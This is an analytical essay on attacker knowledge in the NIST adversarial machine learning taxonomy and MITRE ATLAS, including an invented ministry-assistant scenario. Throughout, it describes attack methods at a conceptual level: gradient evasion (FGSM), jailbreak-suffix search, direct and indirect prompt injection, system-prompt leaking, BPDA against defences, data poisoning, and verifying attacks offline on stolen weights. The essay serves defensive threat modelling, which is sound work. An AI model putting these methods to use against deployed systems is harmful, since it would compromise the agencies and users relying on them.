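# Attacker knowledge in the NIST and MITRE ATLAS threat models, and whether governments plan for it

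## What an attacker can know about a deployed AI model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how AI systems learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Much of its working vocabulary comes from two American publications. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is a taxonomy of attacks and known defences from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that develops technical standards and guidelines. *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of the steps that adversaries take against AI systems, from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs federally funded research centres. MITRE created ATLAS because conventional cybersecurity models miss some of the attack paths that AI creates, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID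 and Industry*.

Neither text is binding, so a government body that runs AI can adopt them, borrow a few terms or ignore them. The NIST taxonomy describes its guidance as voluntary and without the force of law. MITRE (2023) offers ATLAS as an aid to threat assessments and to red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weak points.

The NIST and MITRE ATLAS threat models both distinguish attackers by what they know about an AI model, and the best-informed attackers have a copy of it. Judging whether government bodies plan for these attackers requires knowing what a copy does and does not give them.

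### Weights, and what a copy allows

A trained model consists of an architecture, which sets the sequence of calculations, and a very large set of numbers produced by training, called weights or parameters. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode an AI's core intelligence. Anyone with the architecture and the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot log or refuse queries.

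Someone with a copy of the model can also compute its gradients. The model is a function f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ the weights. An attacker picks a score for the output, such as how wrong the answer is, and wants to know which changes to x would raise it most. The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes as each input value changes. With θ, a computer can calculate the whole gradient in one backward pass through the model, which takes roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Without θ, the attacker has to change the inputs slightly and observe the output. The simplest approach takes at least one query per value, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Better methods typically need under a thousand queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but the system's owner may be monitoring them.

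Gradients are the raw material of many evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The Fast Gradient Sign Method does it in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x), y))

Here y is the correct answer and L, the loss, measures how far the model's output is from it. The attack changes every input value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to notice and still alter the classifier's label. Text is harder to attack this way because there is nothing halfway between two words, so attackers on language models use the gradient to help choose which pieces of text to swap. A common goal is to find a string of characters that makes the response begin with "Sure".

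According to MITRE, an adversary who has a copy of a model can also build and test an attack offline, where the victim will find it hard to detect the activity. An attack that succeeds in testing may then work against many devices that run copies of the same model.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models. These models take in instructions and data as a single run of text, so a sentence planted in the data can work as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues liken the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text as a user. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides it in a web page or document that the model will process for somebody else. Neither requires the model's weights. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an attacker who adjusted tactics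 after each response. The attacker broke every defence that relied on the model itself and also got past pattern-matching filters on the input. A copy of the weights would mostly give such an attacker a place to search for injections and practise them.

### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

A threat model states who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and what they know. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. They insist on writing it down, partly because without a threat model nobody can properly test the claim that a defence works. For example, the claim that a filter stops malicious documents means little unless it specifies which documents, who they come from and how much inside information their writers have.

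An attacker's goal can be quite specific. For example, the author of a malicious file wants a malware detector to pass it and has no interest in making the detector flag harmless files. NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the model, from black-box (nothing) through gray-box to white-box (everything). For generative AI, the attacker capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues list are control of training data, query access, control of the documents and other resources that a model takes in while running, and control of the model's parameters.

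In the formula above, θ is something the attacker knows, while ε limits what the attacker can do by capping how much they can change each pixel. Learning θ does not let the attacker exceed that cap.

Stealing a model's weights likewise does not change the agency's copy. A thief who copies the weights file can read every number in it, run it and retrain it, but the agency's model will still give the same answers. To change those answers through the weights, the thief would have to write to the machine that serves the agency or slip an altered file into the supply chain. Those attacks call for different defences, such as comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the original.

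Vassilev and colleagues distinguish knowing a model's parameters from being able to change them, noting that attackers who cannot modify the parameters may still need access to them for the stronger attacks. Their chapter on generative AI makes this distinction a little less clear by giving openly accessible weights as an example of how an attacker comes to control a model. Attackers do control their own copy, and a few rounds of training can remove its refusals. That copy is all a person needs to get a model's help with a crime, but an agency worried about its own system has to ask whether an attacker can change the copy that the system runs on.

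### The rest of the deployed system

A deployer usually adds things to a model before putting it to work, and an attacker may know any of them, or none:

- Fine-tuning is further training on the deployer's own examples. It shifts the weights, so the deployed numbers are no longer quite the ones the developer first produced.
- A system prompt is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language, which the application places ahead of each input. Such prompts control an application's core logic and often contain sensitive information, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026).
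- Filters are separate programs, sometimes models themselves, that screen what goes in or comes out. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a filter of this kind may fail on the same cases as the model it guards.
- Connected data and tools include document stores that the application searches before it answers, and functions that the model can trigger, such as sending an email.

Someone who chats with a public assistant may obtain its system prompt without gaining access to the weights. The threat model in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) has a defender who controls the system prompt and the surrounding application but not the weights. Similarly, an agency that buys access to a commercial model can quickly rewrite the prompt but relies on the developer to secure the weights.

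### Three routes to a copy

A weight holder is an adversary who has a copy of the deployed model's weights. An adversary can become one in two ways and can come close in a third.

The obvious way for an attacker to learn about a deployed model is to steal its weights. In the RAND report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues estimate which attackers, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations, could carry out each kind of attack. They distinguish 38 attack vectors, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

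If a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker doesn't need to steal them. Vassilev and colleagues treat the developer's decision as a choice between open release, which lets others reuse and modify the model, and access through a hosted service. An agency that builds on an openly released model should assume from the start that its adversaries have the base weights. Closed models give limited protection. MITRE points out that many applications run on the same hosted model and share its weaknesses, so an attacker can look for a flaw through an ordinary account and then use it against another customer.

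The remaining route is to copy a model by querying it. *Extract AI Model*, an entry in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, describes an attacker who queries the model repeatedly and uses the answers as labels to train a separate model that imitates it. The imitation has its own weights, so its maker is not strictly a weight holder. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Jagielski and others showing that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy is, in general, computationally out of reach. They also cite work by Carlini and others that recovered one layer of commercial language models, up to certain symmetries, through queries alone.

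Attackers can use an imperfect copy of a model to prepare attacks on the original. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) explains that these attacks tend to work because different models often make the same mistakes. It also warns that a black-box model may later become a white box. A breach at the developer can make an agency's threat model out of date even if nothing changes at the agency.

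### Kerckhoffs's rule

Security engineers have long planned for attackers who know how a system works. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La Cryptographie Militaire*, which set out six principles for military ciphers. The famous one, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of key, and that everything else should be considered public knowledge. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, a recent reprint, argues that a further requirement, that users can replace the key, deserves more attention than it gets.

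The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the rule a mathematical form in work he first wrote up as a confidential report in 1946. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* treats a cipher as a family of transformations T₁, T₂, … Tₘ. The key selects one of them, Tᵢ, and the enciphered message is E = TᵢM, where M is the original message. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole family and the probability of each key, but not which key was chosen. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because one must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. A system with only one possible key has no secrecy, since the enemy then knows everything that the legitimate receiver knows.

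Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning, saying that a defender should assume the adversary knows how the defence works. The defender may keep only a small secret, which must be easy to replace and must not leak any information to an adversary who queries the system.

Model weights are hard to replace and hard to protect from extraction. Replacing them means training again, which is slow and expensive for a large model. It may not help much, because the new model is likely to share many of the old one's mistakes. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) compares learning weights from queries to a chosen-plaintext attack, in which a codebreaker chooses the messages that the cipher encrypts. Neural networks are designed for accuracy, unlike ciphers, which are designed above all to withstand such attacks.

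System prompts are easy to replace, but they leak. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, an attacker who could only send messages extracted a planted secret from about eight in ten models. Refusing to answer is not a complete defence, because even a model's harmless replies carry traces of a secret in its input. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), a trained adversary recovered full Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

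Once an attacker has the weights, an ordinary model is close to Shannon's system with only one key. No key remains unknown, so the attacker can compute exactly what the model will do with any input.

The parallel is limited because a cipher protects a message, whereas a classifier has to behave correctly. A model that behaved correctly on every permitted input would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle even if its weights were public. Researchers have tried to build such models, chiefly by training on adversarial examples or by adding random noise to the input and taking the most likely answer. Vassilev and colleagues regard these methods as among the most promising, but the methods reduce accuracy, and common machine learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can give.

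Other researchers have tried to restore a secret key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses one to transform each image just before it enters the model, so an attacker who has the weights still lacks the key. But changing the key means retraining the model, so it would be hard to call the key "easily replaceable" at the scale of a modern language model. A cheaper option is to keep secrets out of the model and have conventional software, for which Kerckhoffs's rule still works, check passwords and permissions. As *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* argues, a model cannot leak a credential that never enters its input.

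### An invented example: the ministry's assistant

Suppose a ministry uses an AI assistant to decide which department gets each incoming document and which documents are urgent. The supplier built it on a closed commercial language model, one whose developer does not publish the weights, and fine-tuned that model on ministry files. The assistant has a system prompt with the sorting rules and an input filter that rejects suspicious documents before they reach the model. A foreign intelligence service has stolen the base model's weights, but not the fine-tuned weights or anything else.

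| Item | Knowledge or capability | The foreign service's position |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's weights | Knowledge | Has an exact copy |
| Weights after fine-tuning | Knowledge | Lacks them |
| Ministry files used in fine-tuning | Knowledge | Lacks them |
| System prompt and input filter | Knowledge | Lacks both, and can only guess |
| Sending the ministry a document | Capability | Can do so, as any member of the public can |
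| Seeing how the assistant sorted it | Capability | Cannot |
| Changing the model that the ministry uses | Capability | Cannot |

Strictly speaking, the service is not a weight holder, because it has only the base model and the deployed model is a fine-tuned version. It is still far better placed than an ordinary correspondent. It can run the base model in private, write its own version of a sorting prompt, and fine-tune its copy on the kind of letters that a ministry probably receives. It can then test thousands of letters with hidden instructions on this copy and post only the one that works best, so the ministry would see a single letter. The service would not know whether that letter had got past the filter, or whether the deployed model's fine-tuning had changed it enough to spoil the attack.

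## How NIST defines white-box, gray-box and black-box attackers

The foreign service in the ministry example has a copy of the base model and lacks nearly everything else. To describe positions like this, Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks into three types according to what the attacker knows. The definitions are in section 2.1.4 of their taxonomy:

- White-box attacks assume an attacker with full knowledge of the machine learning system, "including the training data, model architecture, and model hyperparameters". Hyperparameters are settings that the developer picks before training, such as the number of layers or the size of each training step.
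- Black-box attacks assume an attacker with minimal knowledge, and sometimes none at all. This attacker may be able to query the model, but has no other information about how the developer trained it.
- Gray-box attacks cover the range in between. The attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or "the model and its parameters but not the training data". Other gray-box attackers have data that resemble the training data, or know the feature representation, which is the way a system turns a raw file or transaction into the numbers that the model takes in.

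These labels describe attacks, so one attacker can carry out more than one type. Someone who trains a substitute model knows everything about it and can mount a white-box attack on it, then use the result against a victim's model they know almost nothing about. An attack built on one model and used against another is called a transfer attack. The foreign service's private rehearsals are white-box attacks on the base model, and the letter it sends is a transfer attack on the ministry's assistant.

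### Capabilities are on a separate list

Section 2.1.3 covers what attackers can do to predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs the model receives in use, or the source code of the learning algorithm, and may also have query access. The list also includes "label limit", a restriction under which the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. This is realistic in malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures determine the labels. The shorter list for generative AI, in section 3.1.3, leaves out the label limit and control of source code.

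A thief can read a model's weights without being able to change the deployed model, and an attacker can also influence a model without knowing anything about it. In label flipping, for example, the attacker inserts training examples with wrong labels. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a black-box strategy because it requires no knowledge of the model, although ruining the model's overall performance may take a large share of poisoned examples.

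NIST's diagram of attacks on predictive AI puts the attacker's goals in the middle and the capabilities around the rim. The attacker's knowledge appears only in the name of one attack class, black-box evasion (NISTAML.025). White-box evasion has no identifier of its own and shares the general entry for evasion. An agency that organises its risk register by these identifiers could therefore log black-box evasion, but would find no code for an attacker who already has the weights. The nearest is model extraction (NISTAML.031), which is a way of obtaining information about a model.

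The NIST taxonomy mostly excludes weight theft as people usually picture it, with an intruder copying a file from a server. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. They count the result of such a theft as attacker knowledge, whereas ATLAS records access to a model as something an adversary achieves during an attack.

### Worst cases and practical cases

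Vassilev and colleagues write that white-box attacks "operate under very strong assumptions" and are worth analysing mainly to test a system against worst-case adversaries and to evaluate defences. They call black-box attacks "the most practical" because the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have.

Some of their evidence from real attacks fits this view. Apruzzese and others examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. The identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else, or wore masks, which doesn't require access to a model's weights.

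Neither case is much evidence of how a foreign intelligence service would behave. The people who tried to fool ID.me wanted unemployment benefits. The phishing samples came from those the detector was unsure about, so they would exclude any optimised attack that it had confidently classified as legitimate.

Whether white-box access requires "very strong assumptions" also depends on the model. Vassilev and colleagues present it as a demanding assumption in one chapter, but in section 3.3.1, on attacks by a language model's own users, they write that open-weight models, which attackers can download, offer "ready white-box access". Attackers can use these models to find universal triggers, strings of text that draw out a compliant answer whatever the rest of the request is. Because such triggers transfer between models, attackers can feasibly use open models to attack closed ones.

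The passage calling black-box attacks "the most practical" supports only the claim that they require the least access. Planners need other evidence to judge how hard a particular state will work to get a particular model's weights. A planner who read the phrase as a forecast would prepare for black-box attackers and treat attackers who have the weights as merely a research assumption.

### Why adaptive attacks count as white-box

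An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Vassilev and colleagues include adaptive attacks in their white-box definition because a defence is part of the system, so an attacker with full knowledge of the system knows the defence too.

They have good reason to insist on this, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that they tested against weak attackers and stronger attackers then broke. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Tramèr and others circumvented 13 defences with attacks designed to defeat them, and argued that trying well-known attacks on a new defence is not enough.

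Having a model's weights may not be enough to attack it. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value before an image reaches the model. An attacker who has the weights but doesn't know about the rounding will compute a gradient that leaves it out, and the rounding may erase the change the attacker makes. An attacker who knows about the rounding has a different problem. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient through that step is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to change the pixel. A technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation gets around this by running the rounding as normal on the forward pass, then replacing it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

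An attacker who has the weights is therefore not automatically an adaptive attacker. Even with the fine-tuned weights, the foreign service would not know the ministry's input filter. Someone without the weights, however, may know from the supplier's brochure which filter the ministry uses. That person can design an adaptive attack, but would be at most a gray-box attacker.

### Where the definitions disagree

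A thief who has copied all of a deployed classifier's weights and its architecture, but has never seen its training data, almost exactly matches an example of gray-box knowledge in Section 2.1.4.

In section 2.2.1, on white-box evasion attacks, Vassilev and colleagues use a different definition, in which the attacker "has full knowledge of the model architecture and parameters". They refer the reader back to section 2.1.4 as if the two definitions matched. The definition in section 2.2.1 doesn't mention training data, so the thief is a white-box attacker under it.

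For generative AI, section 3.1.3 describes white-box attackers as having "full knowledge of the ML system including model weights", and it too refers back to section 2.1.4. The thief knows the weights but not the whole system, which is gray-box on a strict reading but white-box if the weights are what matter. The remark about "ready white-box access" favours the looser reading. NIST (2023) noted in an earlier draft that most companies developing large language models did not release detailed information about their training data, so downloading a model would rarely give white-box access if that required the training data.

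The chapter on poisoning, in which attackers corrupt the training process, defines white-box attacks most strictly. There, Vassilev and colleagues call early attacks on spam filters and on generators of computer-worm signatures white-box because the attackers knew the training algorithm, the feature representations, the training datasets and the models.

The differences make more sense when one looks at what each kind of attack can use. The gradient in an evasion attack, ∇ₓ L(f_θ(x), y), depends on the architecture f, the weights θ and the loss L. The training data do not appear in it, so an evasion attacker who has f and θ gains little more from seeing them. In optimisation-based poisoning, the attacker adds a set of examples P to the training set D and solves two problems, one nested inside the other:

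maximise over P: L(θ*(P)), where θ*(P) = the θ that minimises the training loss on D ∪ P

The inner problem is to predict which weights the victim's training will produce, and the outer problem is to choose the poison P that makes those weights perform worst. The inner problem depends on the training data D, so an attacker who does not know D cannot solve it exactly. The usual gray-box method is to craft the poison for a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the victim's model.

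On this reading, a white-box attacker knows everything that the attack can use. This would reconcile the evasion and poisoning chapters, but it would not resolve the problem with section 2.1.4. The gray-box example there, an attacker who knows everything but the training data, is not tied to any kind of attack, and Vassilev and colleagues state that the section also applies to generative AI.

The word "system" is also ambiguous. In its notes to the reader, NIST uses "AI system" interchangeably with "AI technology" and "AI applications", and allows "system" to mean the wider organisation or social setting in some contexts. Full knowledge of the system could therefore mean knowledge of the model alone, or also of the system prompt, the filter and the staff who read the output.

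The label matters because section 2.1.4 links worst-case testing only to white-box attacks. If an official classifies an attacker who stole a model's weights as gray-box, the section's description of gray-box attacks gives examples of what such an attacker might know, but doesn't say that anyone should test against one.

### The ministry's assistant under each wording

Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models may also do predictive tasks. Sorting documents is a predictive task, so both the evasion chapter and the generative AI chapter could apply to a generative model that does it. The table shows what an attacker must know to count as white-box under each wording. "Implied" means that the wording requires full knowledge without naming the item.

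| Item | The foreign service | Section 2.1.4, general definition | Section 2.2.1, evasion | Section 3.1.3, generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Knows it | Named | Named | Implied |
| Weights after fine-tuning | Lacks them | Implied | Named | Named |
| Training data, including ministry files | Lacks them | Named | Not required | Implied |
| Hyperparameters | Knows a few, such as the number of layers | Named | Not required | Implied |
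| System prompt and input filter | Lacks both | Implied | Not required | Implied |
| Label for the service now | | Gray-box | Gray-box | Gray-box |
| Label if it also steals the fine-tuned weights | | Gray-box | White-box | Gray-box or white-box |

All of NIST's wordings currently classify the service the same way, because it has the base model's weights but not the fine-tuned ones. If it also stole the fine-tuned weights, the wordings would give different answers. Under section 2.2.1 it would have full knowledge, even though it still wouldn't know the system prompt, the filter or the ministry's files.

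The labels also leave out things a security officer would want to know, such as whether the attacker can see the system's output. The service cannot see how the assistant sorted its letter, but a member of the public who chats with a government help desk can see every answer. That person has a capability the service lacks, even though the person is a black-box attacker and the service is not.

### How the wording changed between editions

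NIST has been revising this vocabulary since its first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). Four of the five authors worked at MITRE. The draft defined a white-box attacker as having "complete knowledge of the model including architecture, parameters, methods, and data". A gray-box attacker had partial information, which could include the architecture, parameter values, training method or training data. A black-box attacker knew nothing about the model except samples of its training data or input-output pairs obtained by querying it.

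The glossary by Tabassi and colleagues had entries for all three levels, with the alternative names perfect-knowledge, limited-knowledge and zero-knowledge attack. It said that a perfect-knowledge attacker knows the model's parameter values, architecture and training method, "and in some cases its training data as well". The disagreement about training data was therefore already present in this glossary. Tabassi and colleagues compiled the definitions from published surveys and, where these varied, gave priority to recent, general and commonly used ones. They may have inherited the disagreement from the literature.

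NIST withdrew its 2019 draft on 8 March 2023 and replaced it the same day. The definitions in the 2023 draft are essentially the current ones, including the "very strong assumptions" of white-box attacks and the practicality of black-box ones. The new white-box definition listed the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters, but dropped the parameters, which the 2019 draft had named. Since the list begins with "including", the omission does not exclude them, and an attacker without the weights could hardly have full knowledge. But the general definition has not named the parameters since, although they matter most to an attacker who wants to steal the weights. The 2023 draft had no separate part on generative AI. Vassilev and colleagues took comments on it until 30 September 2023.

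The January 2024 edition (NIST, 2024) kept the definitions almost word for word and added a part on generative AI. In the introduction to that part, NIST promised to review attackers' knowledge and access, but the list of capabilities that followed left out knowledge. The list also replaced control of the model's parameters with control of source code.

The wordings that conflict with section 2.1.4 first appeared in the March 2025 edition. Vassilev and colleagues added the sentence about architecture and parameters to the evasion chapter, the sentence about model weights to the generative AI chapter, and control of parameters to the generative list. Several smaller corrections suggest closer attention to what attackers with inside knowledge can do. For instance, the 2024 edition described all privacy attacks as relying on query access, but the 2025 edition makes an exception for those that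 require knowledge of the training data, architecture or parameters. The general definition did not change, apparently because Vassilev and colleagues updated the chapters around it without going back to it.

On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor, NIST Special Publication 2400-102 E2026, with comments due by 18 December. Its abstract still lists attacker knowledge as a dimension of the taxonomy, alongside goals, objectives and capabilities. In a bulletin the same day, NIST (2026) said the draft focuses on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems". SI, short for "super intelligence", has been the US administration's name for all AI since September 2026. The draft adds an index of attacks on agents, which are programs that act on their own to pursue a goal someone else has set. The bulletin does not set out the three levels of knowledge.

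Listing what an attacker knows matters more when the target is an agent. An attacker trying to hijack an agent would want to know which tools it can call, what permissions it has and which documents it reads. NIST's general definition from 2025 covers these only as part of full knowledge, since none of them is training data, architecture or a hyperparameter.

### Are three boxes too few?

The three labels are coarse. Tabassi and colleagues listed four items of knowledge for gray-box attackers. If an attacker either knows or does not know each one, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible states of knowledge. One is white-box, one is black-box, and the other 14 are all gray-box. Adding the system prompt and the input filter to the list would give 64 states, 62 of them gray-box.

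Adding more labels would not put these states of knowledge on a single scale from black-box to white-box, because their order can depend on the attack. Suppose one attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and another has its training data and training method. The first is better placed for evasion, because the second must train a substitute model and rely on transfer. For poisoning, the second may have the advantage because they know the data.

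The black-box category is also wide. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, in which the model returns its confidence in each answer, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the final label. They note that some interfaces to generative models return log probabilities, which are the model's estimates of how likely each word was, and that some let the user raise or lower the chances of particular words. An attacker with these features learns more from each query. The taxonomy treats such differences as degrees of query access, which is one of the attacker's capabilities, so they do not affect the label for knowledge.

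For gray-box attacks, Vassilev and colleagues cite a framework by Octavian Suciu and others, published in 2018 and known as the FAIL model, but they do not list its parts. FAIL stands for features, algorithms, instances and leverage. The framework asks how much of each the attacker has:

- Features are the properties of an input that the model takes into account. For a malware detector, they might be the permissions that an app requests.
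- Algorithms are the learning method and the model that it produces. Stolen weights fit most naturally here.
- Instances are the training examples.
- Leverage is the set of features that the attacker can actually change. The author of a malicious app can add a harmless permission but may be unable to drop one that the app needs in order to work.

FAIL describes the foreign service more fully than "gray-box" does. The service knows much of the algorithm, because it has the base model but not the fine-tuning. It has none of the ministry's own instances, and its leverage covers only the text of its letter, not the rest of the assistant's input. Features matter less here, because a language model takes in the text more or less directly.

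FAIL does not fit the NIST scheme neatly, however. Leverage is something the attacker can do, so the framework combines knowledge and capabilities, which NIST keeps separate. That may be sensible for classifiers, where knowing about a feature is of limited use to an attacker who cannot alter it. The framework is also dated, since Suciu and colleagues introduced it with StingRay, a poisoning attack on classifiers, and it has no obvious place for a system prompt or an input filter.

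Defenders of the three categories can reply that NIST never meant them as a measuring scale. Vassilev and colleagues aim at "a common language" for a fast-moving field. They describe the terminology as a non-exhaustive starting point, and they decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the application. Researchers already use the three terms, and an official who reads that an attack is black-box learns that it needs no inside information. A list of 62 kinds of gray-box attacker would be hard to remember, and any fixed list of items would need revising whenever developers added a new component. When precision matters, the person writing the threat model can list what the attacker knows, as in the ministry table.

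This seems a good answer to the complaint about coarseness, since a rough vocabulary is still useful if people mean the same thing by the same word. But the NIST text does not ensure that they do for "white-box". Suppose the ministry's contract requires the supplier to test the assistant "against white-box attackers as defined by NIST". A supplier who gives the testers the architecture and the fine-tuned weights has met the definition in section 2.2.1. Under section 2.1.4 the testers should also have the training data, and the supplier cannot provide all of it, because the base model's developer holds that model's data. The testers might also not be told about the input filter, and then nobody would try an adaptive attack on it. The ministry would avoid this dispute if the contract required the supplier to give the testers the fine-tuned weights, the system prompt, the filter and the ministry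 files used in fine-tuning.

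## How MITRE ATLAS records access to a model

NIST's labels describe what an attacker knows but not how the attacker learned it. ATLAS describes what adversaries do, so it is a better place to look for ways someone might obtain a model's weights. It consists mainly of tactics and techniques. A tactic is an adversary's aim at some point in an attack, such as avoiding detection. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and many techniques have narrower sub-techniques.

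MITRE lists 16 tactics in the July 2026 release of ATLAS. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. The exceptions are AI Model Access (AML.TA0000), in which the adversary tries to gain some level of access to a model, and AI Attack Staging (AML.TA0001), in which the adversary tailors an attack to that model. All ATLAS identifiers begin with AML, so T0044 is enough to identify Full AI Model Access, the technique that matters most for weight holders.

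### Four kinds of access

AI Model Access has four techniques:

- AI Model Inference API Access (T0040) means sending inputs to the model through its programming interface and reading the outputs. An ordinary paid account may be enough.
- AI-Enabled Product or Service (T0047) means reaching the model indirectly, through a product that runs on it. A benefits website with a chat assistant would be an example. Logs or metadata may give away details of the model.
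- Physical Environment Access (T0041) means changing what the model's sensors pick up, for instance by wearing a patterned scarf in front of a border camera.
- Full AI Model Access (T0044) means "white-box" access, which MITRE defines as complete knowledge of the model's architecture, parameters and class ontology.

NIST would class the first three as capabilities, because they consist of querying the model or controlling its inputs, and full access mostly as knowledge. ATLAS therefore combines in one list two things that NIST separates, and MITRE describes the list as a range of levels. The list works poorly as a scale because the person in the scarf can affect a deployed model without knowing anything about it, and a thief who has every parameter may have no way to send the model an input. Many attacks need both knowledge and capability.

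Full access is one of four techniques in the AI Model Access tactic, so an attack can succeed without it. Some attacks skip the tactic entirely. For example, MITRE records no model access in the case of a malicious package that impersonated a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The tactics also have no fixed order. In a Microsoft red-team exercise, the testers stole a model file and built their attack offline before they used the model's interface, so model access is the sixth of eight steps. A defender therefore cannot stop every attack by restricting access to the model.

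### What counts as full access

A class ontology is the set of categories that a model can assign. For an aerial surveillance model, it might include cars, lorries and tanks. An attacker needs it to choose which wrong answer the model should give. For example, to make a tank pass for a lorry, it helps to know that the model has a category for lorries. MITRE lists finding out the ontology alone as a separate technique (T0013), in which the attacker queries the model repeatedly or reads its documentation.

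ATLAS's definition of full access does not mention training data. It matches NIST's chapter on evasion attacks in this respect and is looser than NIST's general definition.

Class ontology fits language models badly, because a language model produces text and usually gets the categories for a particular job from its instructions. The ministry's departments are listed in the assistant's system prompt, so someone who stole the fine-tuned weights would, on a strict reading, still lack the ontology. This hardly matters in practice, since ministries publish lists of their departments.

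An adversary can have full access to a model without having a copy of it. MITRE writes that adversaries with full access "may exfiltrate the model", which makes copying a further step. An employee of the supplier who can read the weights on the company's server already has full access, but becomes a weight holder only by taking them away. Copying can also come first, as when researchers gained full access by taking the model files out of the Google Photos app.

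MITRE has a separate technique, Manipulate AI Model (T0018), for changing the victim's model. It covers tampering with weights, architecture or the templates that assemble a model's prompt. NIST makes a similar distinction between knowing a model's parameters and controlling them.

### Crafting the attack and testing it

T0044 points to two techniques that full access makes easier. In the first, Craft Adversarial Data (T0043), the adversary modifies an input so that the model gives the answer they want. MITRE divides it into five sub-techniques, three of which depend on how much access the adversary has:

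- White-Box Optimization (T0043.000) works directly on the target model, to which the adversary has full access. MITRE calls the resulting examples the "most effective against the target model".
- Black-Box Optimization (T0043.001) works through the model's interface. It generally gives weaker results.
- Black-Box Transfer (T0043.002) is the ATLAS version of a transfer attack. The adversary builds it on proxy models, which stand in for the target.

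The other two are modifying an input by hand and adding the trigger for a backdoor already planted in the model. Neither requires a copy of the weights, although someone modifying an input by hand may use what they know about the model.

In the second technique, Verify Attack (T0042), the adversary checks that the attack works, either through the interface or on an offline copy, and can then wait for a convenient moment to use it. MITRE warns that defenders may miss this check even when it happens online, because it can take only a few queries.

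An offline copy is especially useful against edge devices, which run the model on their own hardware, because an attack verified on the copy may work on every device with the same model. Suppose a police force installs 500 cameras with the same model file. Somebody who steals one camera and extracts the file can test attacks on it, and the other 499 cameras will record nothing unusual until the day of the attack. Replacing the stolen camera would not help, because the force would have to change the model on all the others.

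### The link that breaks for language models

MITRE tags each technique with the platforms it applies to. T0044 (full model access) and Verify Attack apply to predictive, generative and agentic AI. T0043 (crafting adversarial data) and all its sub-techniques apply to predictive AI only. An official who looks up full access to a language model and follows the link to adversarial data therefore reaches an entry that isn't tagged for generative AI.

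Other techniques cover attacks on language models. In LLM Prompt Crafting (T0065), adversaries use what they know about the target to write prompts that get past its defences, and revise them until they work consistently. In LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068), they hide the text, for example by giving it the same colour as the page. LLM Prompt Injection (T0051) covers the injection itself. MITRE does not mention white-box access or weights in any of the three.

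MITRE ATLAS records access to a model in its entry for LLM Jailbreak (T0054), the technique of making a language model produce output it is meant to withhold. MITRE distinguishes black-box optimisation, which suits commercial models that the adversary can only query, from white-box optimisation, which it places in the "open-source setting". It also describes adversaries who fine-tune or edit a model so that it stops refusing, including cases where they have gained full access to the target.

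The way ATLAS records access covers the criminal who wants help from a model better than it covers the ministry. The ministry's assistant has no reason to refuse to sort letters, but it might obey an instruction hidden in one. Prompt injection can succeed without the weights, which may be why MITRE leaves them out. But optimising a string of text against a model's weights works in much the same way whether the aim is to stop a refusal or to make the model follow a planted instruction. ATLAS also gives readers little reason to connect white-box optimisation with a closed model whose weights somebody has stolen.

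One way around the broken link is to tag the ministry's assistant as predictive as well as generative, since sorting documents is a predictive task. T0043 and Evade AI Model (T0015) then apply. T0015 covers inputs that stop a model from correctly identifying their contents.
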